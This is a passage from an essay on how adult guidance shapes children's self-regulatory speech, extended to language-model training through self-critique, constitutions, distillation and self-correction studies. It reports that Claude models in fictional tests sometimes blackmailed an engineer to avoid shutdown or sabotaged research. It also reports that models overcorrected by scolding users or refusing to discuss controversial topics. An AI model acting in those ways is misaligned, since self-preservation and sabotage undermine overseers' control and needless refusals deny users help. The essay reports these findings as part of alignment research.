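Al-Namlah and colleagues observed no parents and inferred how Saudi parents behave from earlier accounts, some of them about Palestinian teenagers or Korean mothers. The Saudi children also attended private schools in a major city, where parents may be less traditional. The comparison of how much self-regulatory speech children used seems to have covered only the 109 who used any, and a sample of that size would often miss a difference of less than half a standard deviation. The researchers also added audible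 and whispered remarks together, so the totals could match even if children in one country spoke aloud more and whispered less. The study does show that this kind of speech is common in two very different cultures.

### Schooling and adults' self-talk

Adults also guide children in schools, and some people never had much schooling. The Spanish studies that linked education to less frequent and quieter self-talk involved middle-aged people at an adult education centre. Some could not read, some were learning, and others read fairly well. The researchers gave them sorting tasks of varying difficulty.

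Winsler suggests that schooling and literacy may matter as well as age, or even instead of it. On this view, what looks like a natural timetable in American five- to ten-year-olds is partly an effect of starting school. The idea fits Vygotsky's belief that learning to write changes how people think.

A simpler explanation is that the better-educated adults probably found the task easier, because sorting objects into categories resembles schoolwork, and people of any age stop talking to themselves when a task is easy. To rule this out, researchers would need tasks that both groups find equally hard, perhaps including some that the less educated adults do at work.

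Adults who had missed years of teaching still talked themselves through problems. Their schooling was related to how loudly and how often they did so, which is roughly what the weak reading predicts.

### Deaf children of hearing parents

A deaf child can miss most of the language around her even when her parents are devoted. Morgan, Figueroa and de Diego-Lázaro (2026), in *Language and Cognitive Development in Deaf Children*, report that only 5% to 10% of deaf and hard-of-hearing children have deaf parents, who can usually sign with them from birth. The rest have hearing parents, most of whom have never encountered a signed language before.

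Hearing parents of deaf children also find it harder to scaffold. Jamieson (1994), in *Teaching as Transaction*, filmed mothers teaching their preschoolers to put together a wooden pyramid, much as in Wood's study. Hearing mothers of deaf children adapted less to their children's needs than deaf mothers of deaf children or hearing mothers of hearing children did. The difficulty seems to come from the mismatch in hearing between mother and child. In a 1995 review, Jamieson reports that deaf mothers and their deaf children share many of the effective ways of keeping an exchange going that hearing mothers and their hearing children use. For example, a child can't look at the puzzle and at her mother's hands at once, and a deaf mother is likely to know from experience to wait until her child looks up.

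Self-directed language can be signed as well as spoken. Jamieson's 1995 paper *Visible thought* is about deaf children's signed and spoken private speech. Al-Namlah and colleagues mention observations of deaf children signing to themselves in what looked like self-regulatory dialogues. Akamatsu, in *Thinking with and without Language*, argues that a natural sign language is all a deaf child needs to develop inner speech. So deafness alone doesn't explain why a deaf child's self-directed language is poor.

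Most of the later research measures executive function instead. *Deaf children's non-verbal working memory is impacted by their language experience* compared hearing children, deaf children who had signed from birth, and deaf children who had not. Only the late signers did badly, which fits the idea that a lack of early language, rather than a lack of hearing, harms working memory. This was the case even though the tasks required the children to remember shapes and positions, not words. But only eight of the children had signed from birth.

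*Early Access to Sign Language Boosts the Development of Serial Working Memory*, by Terhune-Cotter and Dye, has a much larger sample. They followed 103 signing children, aged 7 to 11 at the start, for two years. The children watched a series of items and judged whether each matched the one shown one or two steps before. According to Morgan and colleagues, children who had signed early with deaf caregivers improved faster, and how well the children understood American Sign Language accounted for this link.

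Other evidence supports the same conclusion. *The Impact of Early Deafness on Brain Plasticity* cites a study in which deaf children who had signed from birth had executive function similar to that of hearing children. Jenny Singleton observed ten kindergarten teachers in their classrooms, according to Education Week (2016). The teachers had to gesture twice as often to get the attention of deaf children who had little exposure to sign before age three, compared with children who had always signed.

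Some researchers give more weight to hearing itself. *Executive Functions and Deafness* reports that none of the children with cochlear implants in its sample scored in the normal range on tests of executive function, though those who received a working implant earlier did better at planning, working memory and flexibility. An implant gives a child access to sound and spoken language at the same time, so this finding can't show which of them helps.

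Teachers may also misread deaf children's behaviour. *Inattention, Impulsivity, and Hyperactivity in Deaf Children* argues that a deaf pupil who keeps glancing around may be using her eyes to monitor what others can hear, and that her inhibitory control may be fine. This is a good reason to distrust ratings of attention, but it doesn't explain Singleton's result, because the early and late signers were all deaf.

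The evidence is therefore fairly strong for early language but weaker for scaffolding. Deaf parents both give their deaf children a language they can see and adjust their help better, so comparing their children with those of hearing parents can't separate the two effects. Terhune-Cotter and Dye mention parent-child interaction and mothers' stress as possible influences.

Families in which hearing parents learn to sign make it easier to separate the effects of fluent language from those of attentive help. *Language and Cognitive Development in Bimodal Bilingual Deaf Children in Hearing Families*, by Lillo-Martin and colleagues, describes three deaf children who were learning American Sign Language at the same time as their parents. All three developed strong language and age-appropriate thinking skills. Their parents were beginners, so a child apparently doesn't need a fluent model. But the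 children were also learning English from the same parents, and people who learn a new language for their child are probably unusually attentive in other ways.

Some deaf children have had no language model. *Deaf homesigners can create the foundations of phonetics and phonology* studies four American children, aged about three and a half to five, who had learned almost no spoken words and had never seen a sign language. Their mothers spoke to them and gestured as hearing people do. From this, the children built gesture systems with some of the structure of real languages. Susan Goldin-Meadow, who has studied such "homesigners" for decades, says they also use their gestures to talk to themselves.

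Homesigners' self-directed signing is hard to reconcile with the view that children take over their self-talk from what adults say to them. A homesigner can't be repeating her mother's spoken instructions, because she never heard them. But her mother could still point to the right block, shake her head or turn a piece round, which are all forms of other-regulation. Homesigners therefore show that a child can create her own signs for self-talk, but not that she could do so without other people.

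Akamatsu describes some deaf pupils, many of them refugees, who arrived at Canadian schools between the ages of six and ten with no schooling, no language and no system for communicating at home. After several years, they could manage everyday conversation but not the language they needed for schoolwork. Their difficulties show how much early communication matters, but because they had missed so many things at once, no one can tell how much tutoring would have helped.

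### Abuse and institutional care

In a 1991 study cited by Al-Namlah and colleagues, Rafael Diaz, Cynthia Neal and Amy Vachio found that preschoolers from low-income families with a history of child abuse used less task-relevant private speech than lower-risk children. These preschoolers still used some, which is hard to reconcile with the strong reading unless even abusive parents scaffold enough. The result fits the moderate reading, but frightened children may also have learned that it is safer to keep quiet around adults, including researchers.

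Children in institutions are more deprived. In the early 2000s, Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah began a randomised trial in Bucharest with 136 children aged between 6 and 31 months. All had spent much of their lives in institutions where a few staff, working in shifts, looked after large groups. The researchers recruited and supported foster families for half the children, while the other half received the usual care. They also followed children who had always lived with their own families.

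At four and a half, the foster children had an average IQ of 81, compared with 73 for children who received the usual care and 109 for family-reared children. Because the children were randomly assigned to foster care or the usual care, better care must have caused most or all of the eight-point difference. Children who moved to foster homes before they were about two also had much better language than those who moved later, although the age at which they moved was not randomly assigned.

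Self-control recovered less well. Mark Wade and colleagues reported in 2019 that children who had ever lived in an institution were still behind in planning and attention at 16, and that the gap in one kind of working memory had grown. Foster care helped them catch up in some other kinds of memory and learning. But years of ordinary family life, presumably with plenty of adult help, had not closed the gap in planning. The help may have come too late, or early neglect may do damage unrelated to how children learn to guide themselves.

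The Bucharest trial compared foster care as a whole with institutional care, so it does not prove that children need scaffolding. Besides scaffolding, a foster mother gives a child cuddles, conversation, toys and a regular bedtime, and notices when the child is ill. To isolate scaffolding, researchers would have to compare foster parents who gave equally warm care but differed in how they helped with difficult tasks. The trial also measured IQ, language and performance on tests, not what the children said to themselves.

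The trial does suggest that other children are not an adequate substitute for adults, because the children in the institutions were surrounded by peers and this did not make up for the lack of care. Toddlers who have all missed out on conversation can't offer one another much of it. Some adult care therefore seems necessary for normal development. That is a much weaker claim than premise 4, which requires that the adult do something that no sibling, friend or game could do for a child who is otherwise well looked after.

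### Does the partner have to be an adult?

In many of the communities Lancy describes, older children look after younger ones for much of the day. Ashley Maynard filmed Mayan children aged 3 to 11 in southern Mexico as they taught everyday tasks, such as washing a doll, to their two-year-old brothers and sisters. The youngest teachers mostly did the task themselves. By about age eight, children explained and demonstrated the task, commented on what the toddler did and guided the toddler's body. In these families, it is ordinary for an older sibling to do the teaching, as the older brother does in place of the father in the jigsaw example.

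Older siblings may be better tutors than other older children. In a 1993 study by Margarita Azmitia and Joanne Hesser, seven-year-olds learned to build a model with help from either an older sibling or an older child they knew. The siblings explained more and gave the learner more control, partly because the younger children kept asking them for both. Children taught by siblings did better afterwards. By demanding a turn, a child makes the tutor step back, so the handover of control doesn't depend entirely on the tutor's judgement.

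Adults still tend to be better tutors than children. Barbara Radziszewska and Rogoff asked nine-year-olds to plan efficient routes for errands on a map of an imaginary town. Each child worked with an adult, an untrained child, or a child whom the researchers had taught to plan well. When the nine-year-olds later planned alone, those who had worked with adults did best, even compared with those who had worked with trained children. Knowing how to plan was apparently not enough to make a good partner, and the adults were better at talking through the choices and involving the learner in them. At least for planning, this supports the moderate reading but not the strong one, since children with other partners could plan too.

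A partner may not need to know more than the learner. In *When two wrongs make a right* (1982), Gail Ames and Frank Murray studied six- and seven-year-olds who thought that an object's length or quantity changes when someone moves or rearranges it. They paired children who had given different wrong answers and asked them to agree. Many of these children later gave correct answers, and they improved more than children who had not had to settle a disagreement. Since neither child could have taught the other the right answer, each could only make the other notice a problem with the wrong one.

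That sort of disagreement may itself help children develop self-regulatory speech. A girl who has often heard "No, it doesn't go there!" from a friend who is wrong half the time might still learn to ask herself whether it goes there. Piaget had a similar idea about arguments between children, which Vygotsky used to explain how children start talking to themselves. But the experiment tested children's answers, not whether they go on to question themselves aloud.

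Another person's presence is sometimes enough to make children talk more during a task. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough describe a study in which three- and four-year-olds did unfamiliar sorting. The children gave far more running commentary aloud when someone else was in the room, possibly in part for that person's benefit. They mumbled about as much whether or not anyone was there, and the mumbling is more likely to be speech that children use to guide themselves.

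### Pretend play and imaginary partners

Vygotsky proposed that play can support development without a tutor. In *Mind in Society*, he writes that play creates a zone of proximal development, and that a child at play is "a head taller than himself". Elsewhere in his theory, the zone depends on help from someone more capable. In pretend play, the child's role provides some of the support that a helper would otherwise give.

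Sawyer (2023), in *Can Private Speech and Sociodramatic Play Promote Perspective Taking and Reduce Egocentrism?*, explains how children can control their impulses in pretend play without an adult telling them to. Children often want things they can't have yet, such as being a mother or riding a horse, and in play they can pretend to have them. Every role comes with hidden rules. A girl who pretends to be her doll's mother has to do what mothers do, so she controls her impulses, feeding the doll before herself and speaking gently when it "cries".

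Play can also put a child in the tutor's position. Suppose the girl from the jigsaw example sits her teddy bear in front of the puzzle and tells it, "Corners first, Teddy. No, try turning it." She has to notice what Teddy is doing wrong and decide what he needs to hear, as her father used to do for her. Sawyer similarly argues that when a child asks herself "Should this piece go here?", she briefly looks at the task as a parent or teacher would. In Sawyer's transcripts, preschoolers took other points of view in this indirect way more often than by using words such as "think" or "know".

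A 2017 experiment by Rachel White and colleagues suggests that pretending can improve self-control. They gave 180 four- and six-year-olds a dull task and let them take breaks to play a tempting game. Some children dressed up as a character such as Batman and asked themselves, "Is Batman working hard?" They kept at the task longer than children who asked, "Am I working hard?" The words were nearly the same, so the role seems to have made the difference. However, an adult had suggested both the role and the question, so the children were not scaffolding themselves without help.

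Imaginary companions are a purer case, because children usually invent them without being asked. Among the 148 five-year-olds in the ice cream parlour study, those who had one whispered and muttered more, but nobody knows whether the companion or the muttering came first. Recording private speech at age three, before many of the companions appear, could show whether children who later invent one already mutter more than the rest.

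## What guides a language model before it criticises itself

A child who invents a conversation partner has presumably talked with real people first. Something similar may be true of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train some of these models on answers the models have criticised and rewritten themselves, which looks like self-regulation without an adult. If a learner first needs guidance from someone more capable, these models should lack something important, unless they have had more guidance than the term "self-critique" implies.

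In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. The pretrained model can continue almost any text but is an unreliable assistant, so developers train it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two of the model's responses and choose the better one. A second model, the preference model, learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the language model so that its responses get higher scores from the preference model.

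### How a model learns from its own criticism

The best-known method comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, tried to make a model less harmful without asking people to label harmful answers. The first half of the method has four steps:

1. The model answers a request that invites a harmful response. When a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommends an app.
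2. The researchers' instructions tell it to find what is harmful in its answer. It writes that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
3. Further instructions tell it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advises against the idea.
4. The researchers train a model on the request together with the rewritten answer.

They ran steps 2 and 3 four times for each request, each time with one of 16 written principles chosen at random. The 182,831 requests produced about 731,000 rewritten answers. In the second half of the method, a model reads two answers to a harmful request and picks the one that better fits a principle. Its choices replace human ratings of harmlessness, and the rest of the training is the same as with human feedback.

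The training data in step 4 leaves out the critiques, so the model learns to give the better answer straight away rather than to criticise more skilfully. In Vygotsky's account, a child keeps asking herself "what's next?" in shorter and shorter forms, whereas the model keeps only the critiques' effect on its answers.

The critiques may not have contributed much. In samples from their largest model, Bai and colleagues found many criticisms inaccurate or overstated, though the rewritten answers were generally less harmful. Large models did about as well when told to rewrite an answer without criticising it first, and only small models clearly benefited from the critique. Similarly, in research on self-instructional training, impulsive children sometimes improved just as much without the self-talk.

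The method could also fail in ways that the model's own judgements did not prevent. After too much training, some models scolded users or added "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to troubling requests. The researchers rewrote some of the principles to discourage such overreaction.

### How developers use principles now

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) is a long document that replaces Anthropic's earlier list of separate principles and gives reasons for them. Anthropic said when announcing it that Claude uses the document to write training conversations, produce responses that fit its values, and rank possible responses. Future versions of Claude can then learn from this material.

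Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, measured the effect of one round of self-review. The failure they studied appeared in fictional tests, where Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things in 22% of tests.

The researchers had Claude write conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. Claude drafted a response, reviewed the whole conversation against the relevant part of the constitution, and rewrote the response to fit the constitution better. After training on the rewritten responses, the model misbehaved in about 1% of tests. When they left out the final review, the model misbehaved in 19% of tests, hardly better than before training.

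Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the drafts and revisions and also learned from them, which is good evidence that a model can learn from its own revisions without a more capable model to correct it. But people had written the constitution, discovered the failure, and built the tests that showed which step mattered.

The same researchers found that training on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted a similar temptation lowered misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values lowered it to about 3%. A child who has copied the word "slowly" from a trainer may likewise not know when or why to slow down.

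The documents a model is trained on first can also change what it learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a written specification of their behaviour, then trained them further in how to behave. Two models given the same further training could end up with different values if the earlier documents had discussed different specifications.

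OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a comparable document called the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that dozens of employees contributed text and that the company trains models towards the Spec and tests them against it. It mentions techniques such as deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to reason about written rules before it answers. OpenAI considers this helpful but incomplete. The Spec describes the behaviour OpenAI wants, not how it trains for it, so it doesn't show how much of the training relies on self-critique.

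Models can apply such a document roughly as people would. When OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking rank responses according to the Spec, people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. But models that can apply the rules don't always follow them. In separate tests, OpenAI found that compliance with the Spec rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

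People still give feedback directly. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that it pays crowd workers to choose between responses, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour.

### The guidance that came first

An external regulator is any source of correction outside the learner, and the model in Constitutional AI had several before it wrote its first critique. It had already learned from human ratings to follow instructions. People wrote the 16 principles. They also wrote example critiques and revisions, because the model sometimes produced one instead of the other.

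The later training also used human ratings. People supplied 135,296 comparisons of how helpful answers were, about 43% of the total, and a model supplied 182,831 comparisons of how harmless they were. The claim that the method used no human labels is therefore true only of harmlessness.

However, the ratings may not have been essential to the model's judgement. To compare answers for harmlessness, the researchers typically used a model that had only been pretrained, so it had learned from a vast amount of human writing but not from human ratings. They gave it principles and worked examples. On a test of 438 pairs of responses, large language models performed nearly as well as preference models trained on several hundred thousand human ratings. Much of the ability to recognise a harmful answer may therefore come from pretraining text.

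The text used to train a language model is full of people correcting one another. Teachers mark essays, programmers reject each other's code, and strangers on forums explain why a repair won't work. A model trained to predict such text has to learn what people criticise and how they phrase it, so its self-critique develops with outside guidance.

Researchers often use "self-improvement" to include learning with outside help. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) define it as repeated improvement without continuous human supervision. Their definition allows teacher models, separate critics and automatic checks, and they imagine people starting the process and then leaving it to run. This is similar to a child learning from a tutor until she can carry on alone.

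### Corrections meant for someone else

Most corrections in pretraining text concern other people's mistakes. A model trained on them resembles the child who waits while an adult teaches her brother. She may learn a lot from hearing "corners first", but the adult isn't responding to anything she did. This is only an analogy, and neither Bai and colleagues nor Anthropic makes it.

A model can make mistakes that few people make, and its training text may not contain corrections for them. For example, the habit of telling users that they are "valid, valued, and cared for" arose during training, so older text could hardly have included complaints about it. A general objection to empty reassurance might have been enough to correct the habit, but the researchers had to step in.

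Human raters do respond to the model's own output, which makes their feedback closer to tutoring. But a choice between two responses carries at most one bit of information, equivalent to a yes or no, and doesn't show which sentence was wrong or what to try next. Raters also don't follow Wood's contingency rule, since they usually give the same small amount of feedback whether the model has succeeded or failed.

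Ratings can also reinforce unwanted behaviour. In earlier work at Anthropic, crowd workers rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, and the resulting model often refused to discuss controversial subjects. To correct this in later comparisons, Bai and colleagues told workers that if two answers were equally harmless, they should prefer the one in which the model explained its objections.

Developers do adjust their help to a model's failures. Anthropic found the blackmail problem in one generation of Claude, worked out a likely cause, and changed how it trained later ones. This broadly follows the contingency rule, but it happens over months and across different models, whereas the father with the jigsaw can respond before his daughter picks up the next piece.

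### Writers who compare models with children

In *LLMs and the ZPD*, Wallis (2026) applies Vygotsky's ideas to language models and argues that predicting the next word is a form of "primitive thinking", in which a model recalls what usually follows in a familiar activity. On this view, thinking with symbols that stand for things is a cultural skill that adults teach children by interacting with them in the zone of proximal development, and language models would need to learn it too.

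Wallis gives the example of a toddler, Amara, who makes a sound like "duck" when she wakes up. Her grandfather assumes she wants to see the ducks and takes her to the pond. She learns that the sound leads to a trip before she learns that it refers to the birds. The example closely resembles Vygotsky's example of how a baby learns to point.

The example shows why having someone respond to the learner's own actions can matter. Wallis's case against symbolic thinking in models is weaker. It relies partly on the chess-playing of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model from 2023, and on a simulated robot in a maze. These show that prediction can produce competent behaviour without explicit plans, but a model trained to predict might still represent things and reason about them. Models have become far better at reasoning since 2023. Wallis also doesn't discuss whether a model can learn to criticise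 itself.

Anthropic compares its influence on Claude to that of parents raising a child, but notes that it has much more influence than a parent and a commercial incentive. It describes the constitution as a trellis, which supports a plant while leaving it room to grow. This is similar to a tutor's scaffolding, except that a gardener usually leaves a trellis in place, while the tutor's help is meant to become unnecessary.

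### What an adult supplies, and what can replace it

None of these papers divides an adult's help into separate functions and looks for each one in a model's training. The table below does this for five functions suggested by the research on children. Its entries are therefore judgements about typical uses of each method, not experimental results.

| What the adult supplies | Human feedback | Stronger teacher model | Automatic checkers | Pure self-critique |
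|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information the learner lacks | Yes, in written corrections; very little in ratings | Yes, within the limits of the teacher's knowledge | Some, such as which test failed | No |
| An independent standard | Yes, though raters make mistakes | Partly, since teacher and learner may share errors | Yes, if the task has a checkable result | No |
| Help adjusted to the learner's level | Possible, but rare in ratings | Yes, if it responds to the learner's own attempts | Partly, since the result depends on the attempt but the amount of help usually doesn't change | Partly, since the critique addresses the latest answer |
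| Control of frustration | No clear counterpart | No clear counterpart | No clear counterpart | No clear counterpart |
| Handover of responsibility | When developers decide | When developers remove the teacher | Only if developers remove the checker | Nothing to hand over |

Self-critique is "pure" when the model gets no outside help while critiquing its answer, not even a written principle. Constitutional AI is not a pure case because its principles come from outside the model, although the model still has to interpret them and decide whether its answer meets them.

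Missing information is the clearest limit on pure self-critique. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* that when a model makes an error because it lacks knowledge, its own feedback can't identify what is missing. A model that has never encountered the right date can become more doubtful about the wrong one, but further criticism won't supply the right one. Self-critique can still help if the model has the knowledge but failed to use it, just as a girl may need only to remind herself to look at the corners.

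An independent standard matters because a model may repeat its mistake when it checks its own work. Tayal and colleagues cite a study in which a separately trained critic improved reasoning more than self-criticism did. Checkers such as software tests are even more independent. But a test can correctly show that a program failed and the model can still misidentify the faulty line, so an accurate result is not always enough to guide the next attempt.

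Controlling frustration is the hardest function to match. A tutor does this partly because a frustrated child can walk away, whereas a model's training continues until the developers stop it. However, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 sometimes expressed distress during training, and that the negative emotion it expressed in ordinary use came almost entirely from failing at tasks. Whether the model feels anything is unknown, but such states could still affect how it works.

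Anthropic trains for something like composure. In its constitution, it asks Claude to take responsibility for mistakes without excessive anxiety or perfectionism. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on about 12,000 stories, many of which showed an AI character coping with self-criticism, sometimes through an inner monologue. Adding the stories reduced misbehaviour in tests by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the lessons about coping were responsible or whether any stories about a kind, ethical AI would have worked as well. The stories also prepare a model in advance, whereas a tutor can notice during the task that a child's block keeps slipping.

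Self-critique lacks the handover from adult to child in Wertsch's four levels. In Constitutional AI, the model critiques its own harmful answers from the beginning, with no earlier stage in which a person criticises such answers and gradually does less. Anthropic does plan to give Claude more freedom to act as people come to trust it, but that differs from tutoring, in which an adult hands over a particular step once the child can do it.

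### Training methods closer to scaffolding

A more capable model can correct a weaker one on the weaker model's own work. In ordinary distillation, the weaker model, or "student", learns to copy answers that a stronger "teacher" has written. This resembles teaching only by demonstration. In *on-policy* distillation, the student writes an answer first, and the teacher then assesses each word of it. In a common version, the correction is:

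correction for a word = log(student's probability for it) − log(teacher's probability for it)

Suppose the student gives a word a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.1. The correction is log 6, or about 1.8, and training makes the student less likely to choose that word in that position. If both give it 0.6, the correction is zero.

Alibaba's Qwen team tested the approach in its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). A small model that had already learned from teachers' answers scored 55.0% on a 2024 mathematics competition. Further practice with reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6%. Using on-policy distillation instead, in which a stronger model corrects the small one, raised it to 74.4% and took about a tenth as much computing time as reinforcement learning.

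This method supplies what pretraining text lacks: a teacher that responds to the student's own errors. The corrections also shrink as the student matches the teacher more closely, which is a little like a tutor gradually withdrawing help. But the method pulls the student towards the teacher's choices throughout. It would penalise a sound approach if the teacher assigned it a low probability, whereas a good tutor accepts a child who builds the pyramid from the corners outwards.

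Developers can also adjust the difficulty of the tasks. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same problem several times, for example 16, and training compares each attempt's score with the average. If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every score equals the average and the model has nothing to learn from. If four attempts succeed and score 1 while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25, so the successes are 0.75 above it and the failures 0.25 below.

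In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore filtered out problems that their model always or never solved. The filter raised the model's score on the same mathematics competition from 42% to 50%. They added it after several other improvements, so its effect on its own might have been larger or smaller.

The filter keeps problems that the model can sometimes solve without help and discards those it never solves. The discarded problems include any that the model could have solved only after a hint. These are the problems in its zone of proximal development, where a tutor would be most useful.

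*Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (2025) is closer to the child research. It studies a small model trained on roughly as many words as a child might hear, and treats caregivers simplifying their language for a learner as an example of working in the zone. Further training on examples of good dialogue made the model's replies more grammatical and coherent, but having the teacher adapt to the learner added little. The large replication of the pyramid experiment also had disappointing results for contingent help. Neither result rules out a benefit for more capable learners.

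Language models could provide a much cleaner test of contingent help than children can. Researchers can start with identical copies of one model, which removes differences in genes, temperament and family. They could give one copy corrections of its own errors and another copy the same number of corrections of someone else's errors. A third copy could receive help that fades as it improves. They could then stop all help and compare how well each copy finds mistakes in new work. Removing all human correction would be harder, because developers would have to remove it from the pretraining text, where it is mixed with almost everything people write.

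## How well models correct themselves without outside help

Researchers can't easily remove human correction from a model's training text, but they can withhold help after training. In tests of intrinsic self-correction, they ask the model a question, then ask it to check and revise its answer without test results, a search engine, the correct answer or a second model. This puts the model in roughly the position of the girl alone with her jigsaw, who can use everything her father taught her but can't ask him whether a piece fits.

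### The early results

Some early successes of self-correction depended on help that was easy to overlook. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, point out that earlier researchers had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. A model that was right the first time then had no chance to spoil its answer. They ran the test with and without this help on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

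| Model and test | First answer | Up to two revisions, stopping once right | Two revisions without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

Even the gains in the middle column may not reflect much self-correction. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, and a model that has to try again can rule out its last choice. If GPT-3.5 had guessed among the remaining options, it would have corrected half of its wrong answers in two tries and scored about 88%.

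The wording of the requests was a second kind of hidden help. In one study of a constrained writing task, the request for feedback explained the task more fully than the original request had. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the original request, the first attempt scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed the field and found no reliable evidence that models could improve their answers to general tasks using only their own feedback. Self-correction did work when models had reliable outside feedback, when developers had trained them for it on a large scale, or when a task was unusually easy to check. They concluded that the main difficulty was producing good feedback.

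### Tasks where a second look helps

Newer results are more mixed. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on several kinds of task and found the largest gains on SAT problems, where the model has to set each variable to true or false so that a logical formula is true. A solution may be hard to find, but the model can check one just by going through the formula clause by clause.

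The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after revision. The puzzles are the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a hard reasoning benchmark, and the exam questions come from Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge.

| Model | SAT problems | Reasoning puzzles | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
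| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro (two versions) | 97.0 → 100 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

On the SAT problems, no model turned a right answer into a wrong one more than 2.1% of the time. But on the puzzles, Haiku changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. On the exam, it got 11% of the questions right at first, but only 2.5% were right both before and after revision. Most of the 13.5% it got right after revision were questions it had first got wrong, which looks more like answering again than finding mistakes.

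Stav and colleagues also had two other models rate how easy it was to check answers to each type of BBEH puzzle. Revision tended to help more when answers were easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65). It helped little or not at all on puzzles such as film recommendations, which scored low for both checkability and reasoning. In the word-association game Codenames, where many clues are reasonable, Haiku replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

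A larger study of 29 open-weight models had less encouraging results. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) found that revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on a causal reasoning benchmark. On BoolQ, when models were told more forcefully to change their answers, they spoiled more right answers than they fixed wrong ones. None of the models in these two studies is among today's strongest.

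### How accurate a critic has to be

Whether revision helps depends heavily on how many answers are right to begin with. For example, a model might get 70 of 100 questions right, criticise all its answers, flag 18 of the 30 wrong ones (60%), and revise every answer it flagged. If revision flips half of the flagged answers, from wrong to right or from right to wrong, it fixes 9 of the wrong ones.

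Self-critique therefore pays only if it spoils fewer than 9 right answers. If the critic flags a share *f* of the 70 right answers, then:

spoiled answers = 70 × *f* × ½ = 35*f*

The number of right answers spoiled stays below 9 only if *f* is less than about 26%. A critic that couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones, and so flagged 60% of both, would spoil 21 right answers and leave the model with 58 right instead of 70.

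The limit becomes much stricter as the model improves:

| Right at first | Wrong answers fixed | Share of right answers the critic can flag before revision does harm |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | 60% |
| 70 | 9 | 26% |
| 90 | 3 | 7% |
| 97 | 0.9 | 2% |

The example makes self-critique look more effective than it is. When a question has only one right answer, changing that answer always makes it wrong, but changing a wrong answer may just produce another wrong one.

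Zhang states the same arithmetic in a form that researchers can measure:

change in accuracy = (share wrong at first × share of those fixed) − (share right at first × share of those spoiled)

Llama-3.1-8B got 17.4% of the GSM8K problems right at first. Revision fixed 35.0% of its wrong answers and changed 19.1% of its right ones to wrong, raising its accuracy by 25.5 percentage points. A model that started at 90% and had the same two rates would lose almost 14 points.

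One remedy is to revise only some answers. Zhang trained a filter to predict from the first answer whether revision would help. Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% on BoolQ with its first answers, 72.3% after revising all of them, and 86.0% after revising only those the filter selected. These results are exploratory, and the filter was trained on the correct answers to other questions, so the model did have outside help.

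Stronger models may also make errors that are harder to fix. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three older models a set of harder GSM8K problems. DeepSeek, which got 94% right, fixed only 16.7% of its errors, compared with 26.8% for GPT-3.5 and 29.1% for Claude 3 Haiku. Li suggests that weaker models make more arithmetic slips, while stronger ones are more likely to misread the problem. But DeepSeek made only 30 errors and fixed five, so there may be little or no real difference.

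Li's figures also show that a model can fix an error without recognising it. Claude 3 Haiku judged only 10% of its wrong answers to be wrong but fixed 29% of them when asked to check and correct its work. It probably got many of them right just by solving the problems again.

### Critics that share the author's blind spots

In the example, the critic caught 60% of the wrong answers, regardless of where they came from. But when a model checks its own answers, a misunderstanding that caused an error will probably also lead it to approve that error. If it caught only 30% of its own errors, the limits in the table would halve, to about 13% for a model with 70 right answers and 3% for one with 90.

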